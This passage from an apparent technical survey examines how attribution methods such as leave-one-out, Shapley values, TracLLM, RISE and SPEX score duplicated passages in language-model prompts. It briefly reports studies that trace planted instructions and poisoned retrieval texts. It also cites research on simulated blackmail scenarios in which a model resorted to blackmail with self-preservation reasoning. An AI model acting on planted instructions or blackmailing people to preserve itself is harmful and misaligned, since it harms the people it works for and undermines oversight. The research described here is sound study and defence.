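| Copies of A | Total when A and B add up | Total when A or C is enough | Total when the answer requires A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
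| 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The common claim that repetition inflates importance therefore holds only when A competes with another source. One formula covers all three cases. If X is the only other relevant unit, the total for the copies is

k/(k + 1) × [v(A) − v(nothing)] + 1/(k + 1) × [v(A and X) − v(X)]

The first bracket is the effect of A on its own, and the second is its effect when X is already present. With more copies of A, at least one is more likely to join before X, so the weight shifts to the first bracket. The copies' total credit rises if A has a larger effect alone than alongside X, and falls if A depends on X for its effect.

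In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive results for a model whose data contain the same feature twice. With conditional filling, the scores depend on whether the analyst treats the copy as a separate feature, even if the model's predictions do not change. If one copy is a sensitive attribute and the other a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could give different figures.

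When Mobius and colleagues divided payments among articles instead of publishers, an outlet with several articles on the same fact received several shares, and the established outlets' share of all payments rose from 41.87% to 45.26%. In another version, the cited blocks were complementary, so an answer had no value unless all of them were available. Publishers that were the only source of at least one cited block then received 66.3% of the payments.

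### Why identical copies get different scores

Identical copies have the same exact Shapley value, but estimates of it usually differ. In permutation sampling, the first copy in each sampled order gets all the credit. A copy's estimated score is therefore the fraction of orders in which it came first. With m orders, the standard deviation of that fraction is

√[(1/k)(1 − 1/k)/m]

With two copies and 25 sampled orders, each copy's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 around the correct value of 0.5. In about two runs out of five, one copy scores at least 0.6 and the other at most 0.4, and another run may reverse which copy scores higher. The two scores add up to 1 in every run.

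With more copies, some may get no credit at all. If there are five copies and only five sampled orders, each copy has a 33% chance of never coming first among the copies, in which case it scores 0, like an irrelevant passage. This probably explains much of why the Shapley estimates of Wang and colleagues missed some of the five planted instructions. With five orders, 68% to 79% of the five highest-scoring passages contained planted text, and with 20 orders, 93% to 98% did. By chance, 67% of copies would be expected to come first at least once in five orders, and 99% in 20.

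More orders helped less when the planted texts were false statements in a search database. Going from 10 to 20 orders raised the share from 82% to 89% on NQ, from 75% to 78% on HotpotQA and from 71% to 76% on MS-MARCO. These texts were not exact copies and may have differed in how strongly they affected the answer, so sampling noise is probably a smaller part of the problem here.

Pairing each order with its reverse removes the noise completely for two copies, because each copy comes first in one order of every pair. With five copies, only the first and last copies in an order get credit from each pair, so the standard deviation falls by only about 13%.

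*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) tested two related remedies for KernelSHAP on prompts with five retrieved documents. One paired each sampled set of documents with the set of documents it left out. The other ran KernelSHAP many times on random selections from the same stored model outputs and averaged the results, which required no further model runs. Using both gave the estimates closest to the exact Shapley values, while pairing alone gave the most consistent estimates from run to run.

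Chen and colleagues give a theoretical bound on the error from sampling orders. If v lies between 0 and 1 and there are n units, then with 95% probability every estimate from M orders is within √[2 ln(2n/0.05)/M] of its exact Shapley value. They use 50 orders for inputs of about ten sentences, which gives a margin of 0.49, too wide to distinguish one of five copies, whose exact value is 0.2, from an irrelevant sentence. But the bound covers the worst case, and for five identical copies the standard deviation of an estimate from 50 orders is only 0.06.

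ContextCite has a different sampling problem. It keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, so on average only one mask in 2ᵏ removes all k copies and shows what the model does without the fact. With five copies, that is one mask in 32, and a sample of 32 masks has a 36% chance of containing none, in which case the copies appear to have no effect. If the sample contains exactly one such mask, that mask also removes about half of the other sentences, and the surrogate model can't separate their effect on the answer's probability from that of the copies.

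The copies are not collinear, even though their texts are identical. Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw each mask uniformly from all possible subsets, so one copy is often present when another is missing, and a regression can separate their effects. With enough masks, every copy would get the same weight, which means the differences between their weights come from sampling noise. LASSO can make these differences larger. The exact weight of each of five copies is only 1/16 of the fact's full effect, so the penalty may set some copies' weights to 0 and keep others that happened to fit the sample better.

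More masks reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 500 masks in their tests with five planted instructions, and about 16 of them would remove all five copies. Between 72% and 90% of the five highest-scoring passages contained planted text.

### Averaging only the largest contributions

TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of a unit's marginal contributions across the sampled orders, instead of all of them. Wang and colleagues justify this with complementary texts, such as two statements that together establish who is taller. A text contributes nothing when it is added before the one it needs, so including those orders in the average lowers its score. The rule also raises the scores of copies, which likewise contribute nothing in most orders.

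With five copies, each comes first in one fifth of all orders. The largest fifth of its contributions are all 1, so it scores 1 instead of 0.2. With ten copies, each contributes 1 in only a tenth of the orders, so half of the values in its largest fifth are 0 and it scores 0.5 instead of 0.1. With k copies, each scores 1 if k is at most 5 and 5/k otherwise.

Sampling makes the result less exact. TracLLM uses 20 orders by default, so it averages four values. Each of five copies has about a 41% chance of coming first in fewer than four orders, and its expected score is about 0.83.

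The rule also prevents the earlier ranking reversal when A has few copies. If A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4, each copy of A keeps the full score of 0.6 with up to five copies. With eight or more, each copy scores below B again.

But scoring each input by its largest contribution means the scores no longer add up to the joint effect. Five copies with exact scores of 1 sum to 5, even though removing all five lowers v by only 1. Taking the largest value also turns random variation into positive scores and can hide that an input lowers v. In "not very good", the Shapley value of "good" for the label "negative" is −0.15. Keeping only the largest of its six contributions would change the score to 0.14.

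When Wang and colleagues planted three copies of an instruction in MuSiQue documents, accuracy improved only slightly as they averaged a smaller share of the contributions. A small gain is expected because each of the three copies already has a Shapley value of 1/3. The gains were larger with five false texts in NQ, where both the share of selected passages that were malicious and the share of malicious texts found rose from 0.78 to as much as 0.90. They chose to keep 20% of the contributions because the results were more stable than with 5%, which would be a single value with 20 orders.

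### The dispute over equal shares

Any method that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must give each copy 1/k of the credit. Supporters see this as fair. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) argues that a document's value should depend on what it adds to the others retrieved for the same query. Under this principle, the only document that can answer a rare question gets a high score, so one with many substitutes gets a low score.

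Jiang and colleagues remove one kind of redundancy before they divide credit among AI agents. If agent B alone can produce the result, they discard any recorded route that uses both A and B, so A gets nothing from it. But two agents that could each produce the result alone still get equal shares.

Chen and colleagues argue that averaging over many sets keeps the scores of repeated sentences from falling to nearly 0, as they do under leave-one-out. In the simplest case, every copy has a positive Shapley value and every irrelevant passage has a value of 0, so ranking by exact values finds all the copies. Wang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for TracLLM with Shapley values, both when any one of a set of texts is enough and when the output requires all of them. The guarantee doesn't cover mixtures of these two cases, such as the one with values of 0.6 and 0.4.

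Critics object that a positive share hides redundancy. Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, considers two identical AI models that can each do a job alone. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although an operator could remove either one without losing anything. The paper proposes measuring the part of a model's behaviour that no weighted mixture of the other models can reproduce. This measure is 0 for both identical models. In a simulation with a strong model, its clone and a niche specialist, the clone got a high Shapley value and the specialist a low one. The new measure correctly identified the clone as replaceable and the specialist as the most distinctive.

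This is a good reason not to use Shapley values alone to decide what to delete. But the proposed measure has the same weakness as leave-one-out, because both identical models score 0 even though the operator needs one of them. Lei You writes that Shapley values are designed to share rewards fairly, which is a different task from detecting redundancy.

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are not a suitable general measure of importance. They point out that the additivity axiom, which helps make the Shapley value unique, has little intuitive justification when a model's features interact. For example, if a model multiplies several independent features that each average 0, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one has a much larger value than the others.

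Kumar and colleagues also argue that people prefer necessary causes to interchangeable ones. In their example, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People tend to name the temperature as the explanation, because neither mutation is necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this tendency incompatible with dividing credit among all three causes.

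They don't calculate the scores, but the beetle example has the same structure as the birthplace question with two copies of A. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the necessary cause does rank first, although it doesn't get all the credit. The objection is stronger for a beetle with only one mutation, because the mutation and the temperature then get 1/2 each.

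*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, or give a relevant feature a score of 0, which can happen when positive and negative contributions cancel out. This cancellation can't happen to the copies in the simple example, because adding a copy never lowers v and sometimes raises it. It could happen with real text, where the same passage may raise v in one context and lower it in another.

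In 2019, Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed an alternative, *Asymmetric Shapley Values*, which gives up symmetry and averages only over orders that fit what is known about causes. If A′ was copied from A, only orders with A first would count, so A would get 1 and A′ would get 0. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

The payment rule that rewards the first publisher works the same way, and Mobius and colleagues found that unreliable publication times could distort it. One specialist website rose from 95th to 4th place under this rule, probably because its recorded times were too early. Attribution has the further problem that the model may have used the later copy.

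Equal division is therefore a reasonable way to share credit, but readers can learn little from a single share about how a unit affects the output. The three units below all have a Shapley value of 0.2, even though they behave quite differently.

| Unit | Effect on its own | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five copies, any of which is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| An independent passage worth 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
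| One of five passages that the answer requires together | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

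## Methods that score groups of inputs or only new information

One score per unit can't show how units depend on each other, so some methods score several units together. They look for a set of words to remove at once, treat copies as a single unit, or score each combination separately. RISE, a 2026 method, keeps one score per unit but counts only information that the rest of the input lacks.

### Removing several units at once

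Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a classifier's label. If L(e) is the label that the classifier gives to text e, and D is a set of words in e, the problem is

minimize |D| subject to L(e without D) ≠ L(e)

For a prompt with the two Joker passages, the equivalent is the smallest set of passages whose removal changes the answer. That set is A and A′, which leave-one-out never removes together.

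Trying every set is impractical, since a review of 120 words has about 190 million sets of five words. Li and colleagues instead trained a second network to choose the words. It keeps or removes each word in the text, and the classifier then labels what is left. If the label changes, the reward is 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of words removed, so the reward is 0.5 for removing two words and 0.2 for removing five. If the label stays the same, the reward is zero. A penalty for switching between keeping and removing within a sentence encourages the network to remove whole phrases rather than scattered words.

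Li and colleagues tested this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, where guests rate aspects such as service and rooms from 1 to 5. A guest's ratings tend to rise and fall together, so for each of four aspects they picked the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the others. They explained predictions from a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention to select relevant words and sentences. Their evidence is a handful of sample reviews, in which the removed words mostly express an opinion about the aspect being rated. The search had to remove more words to change the LSTM's rating than the memory network's, and sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues conclude that the memory network is the better model, but the search network works from the classifier's internal vectors, so removing more words could also mean that the search did badly.

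Even a perfect search for the smallest set can miss redundant units. In the birthplace question with passages A, A′ and B, removing B alone changes the answer, so the search returns only B. Removing A and A′ together also changes the answer, but that set is larger. Finding every important passage requires all the *minimal* sets, which are the sets whose removal changes the answer, but no longer does if any one unit is put back. The degree of responsibility discussed earlier is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains the unit.

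Joint prompt attribution, which Yurui Chang and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends joint removal to generated text. It looks for a small combination of prompt tokens that has a large effect on the whole response. It uses a probabilistic search because there are too many combinations to test them all.

### When removed content comes back

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an attribution method can score each step as a unit. Measuring importance by deletion is harder for a step than for a passage because the model may write the step again. If someone cuts "So the actor is Heath Ledger" from the reasoning and lets the model continue, the model may name Ledger in the next sentence, creating a substitute that did not exist before the cut. The answer then stays the same and the step appears unimportant, even though the answer depended on its content.

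In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues measured a sentence's importance by resampling. They had the model finish its reasoning 100 times and compared the final answers it reached after writing the original sentence with those it reached after writing one with a different meaning. The most influential sentences usually set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues resampled whenever content similar to what they had removed reappeared later, until it stayed out. They used the number of attempts to measure the content's resilience. Important planning statements were hard to remove but had large effects once they were gone. In simulated blackmail scenarios, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail, although a reader might have taken them for the motive.

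### Treating copies as one unit

If someone already knows which passages are copies, the simplest remedy is to keep or remove them together. Suppose a prompt contains k copies of A and another source, C, that also names Ledger. If each copy is a separate unit, the copies together get k/(k + 1) of the credit. Grouping them leaves two units, either of which is enough for the answer. The group joins first in half of the orders, so it gets 1/2 of the credit for any k.

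Grouping also fixes the other distortions from the previous section. In the birthplace question, B scores 1/2 no matter how many times the prompt repeats A. If A is worth 0.6 and an unrelated passage is worth 0.4, the group of A's copies still scores 0.6 and ranks first.

The analyst must decide what counts as a copy, and that decision affects the scores. Adding C to the group, for example, raises the group's score from 1/2 to 1. Similar wording is an unreliable guide, as the *Andor* example and the tests by Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues showed. Running the model on each passage alone would be a better check, though the result would hold only for the question tested.

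Automatic grouping can make the problem worse. SHAP's PartitionExplainer merges only neighbouring pieces of text, so it can fail to group copies that are far apart. Suppose the birthplace prompt contains A, B and A′ in that order, and the tree joins A to B first. The table compares the resulting scores with those from no grouping and from grouping A with A′.

| Grouping | A | B | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|
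| None (Shapley values) | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Neighbours A and B | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Copies A and A′ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

When the neighbours A and B are grouped, they always join one right after the other. A′ therefore joins either before both, when B is still missing, or after both, when the answer is already complete. It never completes the answer, so it gets 0 while A gets 1/4. The two passages are identical, and their scores differ only because of their positions in the prompt.

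### Crediting each point to its best source

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, group information by the points in the answer, so nobody has to identify copies in advance. Their aim is to let AI search services pay the sources behind an answer. A language model splits the answer into key points, such as "Ledger played the Joker" and "Ledger was born in Perth". It then rates from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is

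v(S) = Σ wⱼ × (the highest rating in S for key point j)

where wⱼ is the weight of key point j. A second source adds value only if it supports a point better than the best source already in the set.

This simple form makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. For each key point, the algorithm sorts the sources by rating and divides each increase in rating equally among the sources that reach it. Suppose A has a rating of 1.0 for naming Ledger and a vaguer passage has 0.7. Both reach 0.7, so each gets 0.35. Only A reaches the remaining 0.3, so its total is 0.65. If both had a rating of 1.0, each would get 0.5. The credit for a point adds up to its highest rating, so equally good sources still split it.

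Repeating one fact can't change the credit for another. In the birthplace question, if both key points have a weight of 1/2, A and A′ get 1/4 each and B gets 1/2. Grouping the two copies by hand gives the same scores. But the formula also gives B alone a value of 1/2, although a model that sees only B cannot answer the question.

A bigger limitation is that MaxShapley never reruns the answering model on a shortened prompt. It therefore measures corroborative attribution, which may be acceptable for deciding how much to pay publishers but doesn't show where the answer came from.

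Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and MS MARCO, each with six candidate sources. Two people labelled the relevant sources, and the researchers compared these with each method's highest-scoring sources. They measured agreement by dividing the number of sources in both lists by the number in either. On MuSiQue, with GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley scored 0.88. It used 5.4% of the tokens needed for exact Shapley values based on regenerated answers. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement. MaxShapley's rankings correlated strongly with the exact Shapley rankings on HotpotQA and MuSiQue but only moderately on MS MARCO.

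On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than the exact Shapley values did. One reason is probably noise in the exact calculation, which has a language model write a new answer for each set of sources and then grade it. Patel and colleagues found two answers with the same meaning, one of which drew on an extra, irrelevant source. The grader gave one answer 0.3 and the other 1.0, and it repeated both grades in all ten runs. These grades would give the irrelevant source a marginal contribution of 0.7 in absolute value.

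These tests provide little evidence about copies, which are rare in HotpotQA's source text. When t sources support the same point, Patel and colleagues suggest multiplying the point's value by 1 + λ(t − 1), with λ between 0 and 1. Each of five equally good sources would then get 0.2 at λ = 0, 0.6 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1. They warn that this makes sense only for independent sources, because five reprints of one news story are not five separate confirmations.

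### Interaction scores

An *interaction score* belongs to a combination of units instead of a single unit. For the two Joker passages it is

v(A and A′) − v(A) − v(A′) + v(nothing)

This expression earlier gave −1 for substitutes and +1 for complements. When the input has other units, one can average the expression over all sets of them. In the "not very good" example, the score for "not" and "good" is 0.54 without "very" and 0.57 with it. Both scores are positive because the two words together favour the label "negative" more than their separate effects would suggest.

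The methods below work with *Fourier coefficients*, which carry the same information. For a set T of units, the coefficient is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ ± v(S)

The sum runs over every set S of kept units. The sign is plus if S contains an even number of the units in T, and minus if it contains an odd number. The two small examples give:

| Coefficient | Redundant pair: A and A′ | Complementary pair: A and B |
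|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| A | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| A′ or B | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Both units | −1/4 | +1/4 |

Multiplying a single unit's coefficient by −2 gives its Banzhaf value, which is 1/2 for every unit in the table, so single-unit scores can't be used to distinguish the pairs. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives its interaction score, which is −1 for the redundant pair and +1 for the complementary one.

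The sign of the score can be misleading. If either of two passages is enough to lower the answer's probability, they are substitutes, but the score is +1 because v is 1 with neither passage and 0 with either or both. Saturation can also produce a negative score. In the earlier example where each copy adds 4 to the log-odds, the interaction is −0.64 in probability but 0 in log-odds.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, interpret negative scores in both ways. In a photograph of a dog with a basketball, negative interactions between parts of the dog suggest that the parts are redundant. They also study a modified trolley problem in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini answered it wrongly 92.1% of the time, and a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both mentions of "trolley" suggests that these words together make the model recall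 the usual version. Both readings are plausible, but the negative sign alone doesn't support either, so one also has to look at what each unit does by itself.

### How SPEX and ProxySPEX find interactions

Calculating every interaction quickly becomes impossible. An input of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues rely on *sparsity*, meaning that only a few coefficients are large, and design their masks to find those few:

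1. Choose masks in structured blocks and run the model on each. The Fourier transform of a block's outputs sorts the unknown coefficients into bins and gives only the sum for each bin.
2. Repeat each block with certain units switched in every mask, so that kept units become removed and removed units become kept. A coefficient changes sign if the switch covers an odd number of its units.
3. In bins with a single large coefficient, use the pattern of sign changes to identify its units. The switches come from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy transmissions, so a few wrong signs do not prevent identification.
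4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and check whether other bins now have a single large one.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, replaced the coded masks with a surrogate model that can learn interactions:

1. Draw masks at random, with every set equally likely, and run the language model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
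3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests on film reviews and captioned images.
4. If it improves predictions on runs left out of the fit, estimate the chosen coefficients again by regression.

A single tree can represent the redundant pair. It checks for A first and predicts 1 if A is present. Otherwise, it checks for A′ and predicts 1 if A′ is present and 0 if not. The algorithm converts a tree from the bottom up, taking half the sum and half the difference of the two branches at each check. The check for A′ gives 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for A′. Combining this with the constant 1 on the other branch gives 3/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/4, as in the table.

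Trees suit this task because they add one unit at a time to a combination. They work best when a large interaction among several units comes with large coefficients for its smaller parts. Butler and colleagues checked for this pattern in 20 examples from each of two tasks. They took the combinations with the largest coefficients and removed one unit at a time from each. On average, over 80% of the resulting smaller combinations were also among those with the largest coefficients. In simulations without this pattern, the trees did badly.

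### Accuracy against linear models

Kang and colleagues tested how well each method's surrogate predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random masks per input. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. The LIME column shows results for a linear model fitted with LASSO. The masked units were words in the film reviews and DROP (a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic) and sentences in HotpotQA.

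| Data | Units per input | SPEX | LIME (LASSO) | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX beat the linear model in every row, with the largest gain on short HotpotQA inputs, where questions often depend on several sentences together. SHAP's poor figures are weaker evidence against it than they look, because Shapley values are not required to predict outputs when about half the units are missing.

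Simpler methods sometimes did as well as SPEX on inputs small enough for every pair or triple to be listed. For HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a regression with all interactions of up to three sentences reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. Butler and colleagues report that its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than LASSO's on average, and that the gap widened as they added masks. LASSO stopped improving because a linear model can't represent interactions, however much data it has. Butler and colleagues also used each method to select units to remove, and the output changed more when they used ProxySPEX.

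ProxySPEX can also score parts of a model. One experiment applied it to the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Disabling the heads ProxySPEX picked as least useful left the model answering more history questions correctly than disabling the heads LASSO picked. Interactions between heads explained much more of the variation in accuracy in the last layers than in the first. This fits the earlier evidence that scores for single components miss how components compensate for one another.

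These are good results for inputs with interactions in general, but neither paper tests inputs with a known number of copies. The calculation for k interchangeable copies is not encouraging, because every combination of copies has the same coefficient, −1/2ᵏ, so no small set of large coefficients exists. With five copies, there are 31 coefficients of −1/32 each, and the average interaction between any two copies is −1/8, compared with −1 when there are only two copies. A linear model can explain at most 67% of the variation in v for two copies and 16% for five.

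Trees have an advantage here because they need every part of a combination with a coefficient to have one too, and copies meet this condition. But random masks still rarely remove all five copies, so the fact causes little variation in v. A surrogate could leave it out and still have a high R² on a prompt with other influential passages. Pairs and triples of copies are therefore a realistic target for these methods, but large groups may need masks that remove more of the input.

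### Counting only information that the rest lacks

Sengupta and colleagues' RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation) credits a unit only for information about the output that the rest of the context does not provide.

RISE uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that, across many prompts, passage A names one of two actors equally often and the model always repeats the name. Someone who hasn't seen A can only guess the output, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Seeing A removes it, so A and the output share 1 bit. *Conditional* mutual information is the reduction that remains when the rest of the context is already known:

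I(Cᵢ; T | rest) = average of log [p(T | Cᵢ and rest) / p(T | rest)]

Here Cᵢ is the unit and T is the output. RISE divides this quantity by its sum over all units, so the scores add up to 1.

The RISE formula resembles leave-one-out. For a single prompt, the logarithm is the fall in the output's log-probability when Cᵢ is missing. Unlike leave-one-out, RISE averages over many prompts, and its p(T | rest) corresponds to conditional filling, where the rest of the context can reveal the missing unit. If A′ is an exact copy of A, it reveals A completely, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

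Sengupta and colleagues prove that exact duplicates each get a score of 0. This result conflicts with their motivating example, in which two people give the same directions to a café and a third gives different ones. They write that the explanation should mainly credit the first person and give the second almost nothing. But their formula gives the first two people 0, because each one's advice can be recovered from the other's.

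They also claim, without printing a proof, that adding redundant context leaves the scores of the original units unchanged. They call added context redundant if it provides no information about the output once the original units are known. A copy of an existing unit meets that definition, so it can be used to test the claim. Suppose the output contains two independent facts, one from A and one from B, each worth 1 bit.

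| Context | A | B | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| A, B and a copy of A | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the copy changes both original scores, so the claim is false in general. It holds if the new text is unrelated to both the output and the existing units, like the sentence about hallway lights in the painkiller example. The claim therefore works for irrelevant context but not for repeated context, which is the difficult case for attribution.

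A variant of RISE for shortening prompts has the opposite problem and can give both copies of a repeated fact full credit. It always keeps the most recent part of the context, scores each older unit by what it adds to that part, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Because the score depends only on the recent text, the selector can keep two copies of the same older fact, although Sengupta and colleagues expect the method to suppress duplicates. Choosing one unit at a time and recalculating the scores after each choice would avoid this duplication.

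Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RAG Retrievers*, use the same conditional quantity more cautiously. They compare search systems instead of passages, and treat a value near 0 as a sign that the other systems supply the same information. They also calculate Shapley values and a score for each pair of systems, so two interchangeable systems are not dismissed just because each adds little to the other. Their pair score is positive when two systems are redundant, the opposite of the sign convention used above. They found that search systems built on graphs of related text were redundant with one another, while BM25, an older method that matches words, added information the others lacked.

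### What the RISE experiments found

Sengupta and colleagues compared RISE with attention and with perturbation on questions from SQuAD, using the duplicated, paraphrased and reordered prompts described earlier. Rank stability is the correlation between the rankings before and after the prompt is changed. Duplicate-splitting measures how far credit spreads across repeated units, and lower is better.

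| Method | Rank stability | Overlap of the top five units | Duplicate-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| RISE | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |

RISE had the least stable rankings, although the abstract describes its explanations as significantly more stable than those of perturbation methods. Sengupta and colleagues argue that the rankings should change because RISE moves credit away from copies. That is reasonable when someone adds a duplicate, but it doesn't explain why reordering or paraphrasing should change the rankings. On duplicate-splitting, RISE did better than perturbation but worse than attention.

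In a separate breakdown by type of change, RISE has a stability of 0.69 to 0.74 and a duplicate-splitting score of 0.06 to 0.10. These ranges can't produce the reported averages of 0.31 and 0.50, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The other main test used GPT-2 on 30 examples with overlapping passages. The faithfulness gap is how much more the answer's log-probability falls after removing the two highest-scoring units than after removing the two lowest-scoring ones. The splitting index measures how far credit spreads across overlapping passages.

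| Method | Faithfulness gap (higher is better) | Splitting index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −3.15 ± 6.77 | 0.8445 ± 0.0914 |
| Leave-one-unit-out | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.0139 ± 0.0749 |
| RISE | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.0139 ± 0.0749 |

RISE and leave-one-unit-out have identical figures, including the standard deviations. The most likely explanation is that RISE reduced to leave-one-unit-out in this test, as its formula would for single prompts without the averaging. The results therefore favour both methods over attention but are no reason to choose RISE over simple deletion.

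Sengupta and colleagues also present a prompt in which perturbation gave the question 92% of the credit, while RISE-Lite, a lighter version of their method, gave it almost none. They regard the high score as a fault of perturbation, because removing the question disrupts any answer. But a question is usually hard to recover from the passages around it, so a method that scores inputs by their unique information should score it highly too. It is simpler to keep the question in every run and score only the other units, as in the earlier examples.

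### Zero, a share or full credit

The methods covered so far can give one of five interchangeable copies three quite different scores, even when all their calculations are exact.

| Score for each copy | Methods | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave-one-out, RISE | Does the model need this copy while the others remain? |
| 0.2 | Shapley values, MaxShapley | What is this copy's equal share of the total credit? |
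| 1 | Each passage on its own, TracLLM | Could this copy have produced the answer without the others? |

The first question is the right one for someone shortening a prompt, provided they recalculate the scores after every deletion. The second is right for a service that divides a fixed payment among publishers, and the third for an investigator who must find every planted instruction.

When the copies of a fact are known, a clearer explanation would score the fact by removing all the copies together, then list them under it. For the five Joker passages, it would give a score of 1 to the fact that Ledger played the role and note that any one of the passages is enough.

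## Testing attributions by removal when the input repeats itself

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a real prompt, so researchers usually test a method by removing the units it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. On repetitive input, this test can fail for the same reason that leave-one-out can.

### Removing or keeping the top-ranked units

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used measures for a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let R be the set of highest-scoring units and v the probability of the classifier's original label:

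- comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without R)
- sufficiency = v(N) − v(R)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing R should remove the basis for the label. It also has low sufficiency, because R alone should give nearly the original probability. R contains either as many tokens as people marked on average or the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, with the scores averaged across these sizes.

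For generated text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-probability and remove the top one, three or five sentences:

top-k drop = log v(N) − log v(N without the k highest-scoring units)

Suppose a prompt contains the two Joker passages, A and A′, and a weaker passage W that only hints at the answer. With no passages, the probability of "Heath Ledger" is 0.05. Including at least one copy adds 0.80 and including W adds 0.10, so the full prompt gives 0.95. The Shapley values are 0.40 for each copy and 0.10 for W. Leave-one-out scores each copy 0 and W 0.10, so it ranks W first. The copies tie under leave-one-out, and the table ranks A above A′.

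| Test | Shapley ranking: A, A′, W | Leave-one-out ranking: W, A, A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top 1 (higher is better) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Comprehensiveness, top 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability drop, top 1 (higher is better) | 0 | 0.11 |
| Log-probability drop, top 2 | 1.85 | 0.11 |
| Sufficiency, top 1 (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Sufficiency, top 2 | 0.10 | 0 |

When the test removes one passage, leave-one-out scores better than Shapley, even though its top-ranked passage hardly matters and Shapley's is decisive. When the test removes two, Shapley scores better. Sufficiency shows the opposite pattern, favoring Shapley when one passage is kept and leave-one-out when two are kept, because the second copy adds nothing to A but W does. No single ranking can do best on both measures at k = 2, since comprehensiveness requires removing every copy and sufficiency requires keeping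 only one.

DeYoung and colleagues' results for LIME are consistent with this. On film reviews, which average 774 tokens, comprehensiveness was 0.187 and sufficiency 0.093. The selected words alone were almost enough to produce the prediction, yet removing them had little effect, presumably because reviewers state their verdict more than once in a long review. On SNLI sentence pairs, which average 16 tokens, the figures were 0.437 and 0.389.

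Larger values of k help only if they cover all the copies. With five copies of the decisive passage, a perfect ranking scores 0 at k = 1 and k = 3 and passes only at k = 5. Averaging over several sizes softens the problem but makes scores from different inputs hard to compare. Take a prompt of 100 passages in which a single fact raises v from 0 to 1. If one passage states the fact, a perfect ranking has an average comprehensiveness of 0.83. If ten passages state it, the average is 0.50, because removing the top 1% or 5% has no effect. (DeYoung and colleagues' formula also counts a step with nothing removed, so both averages are over six values.)

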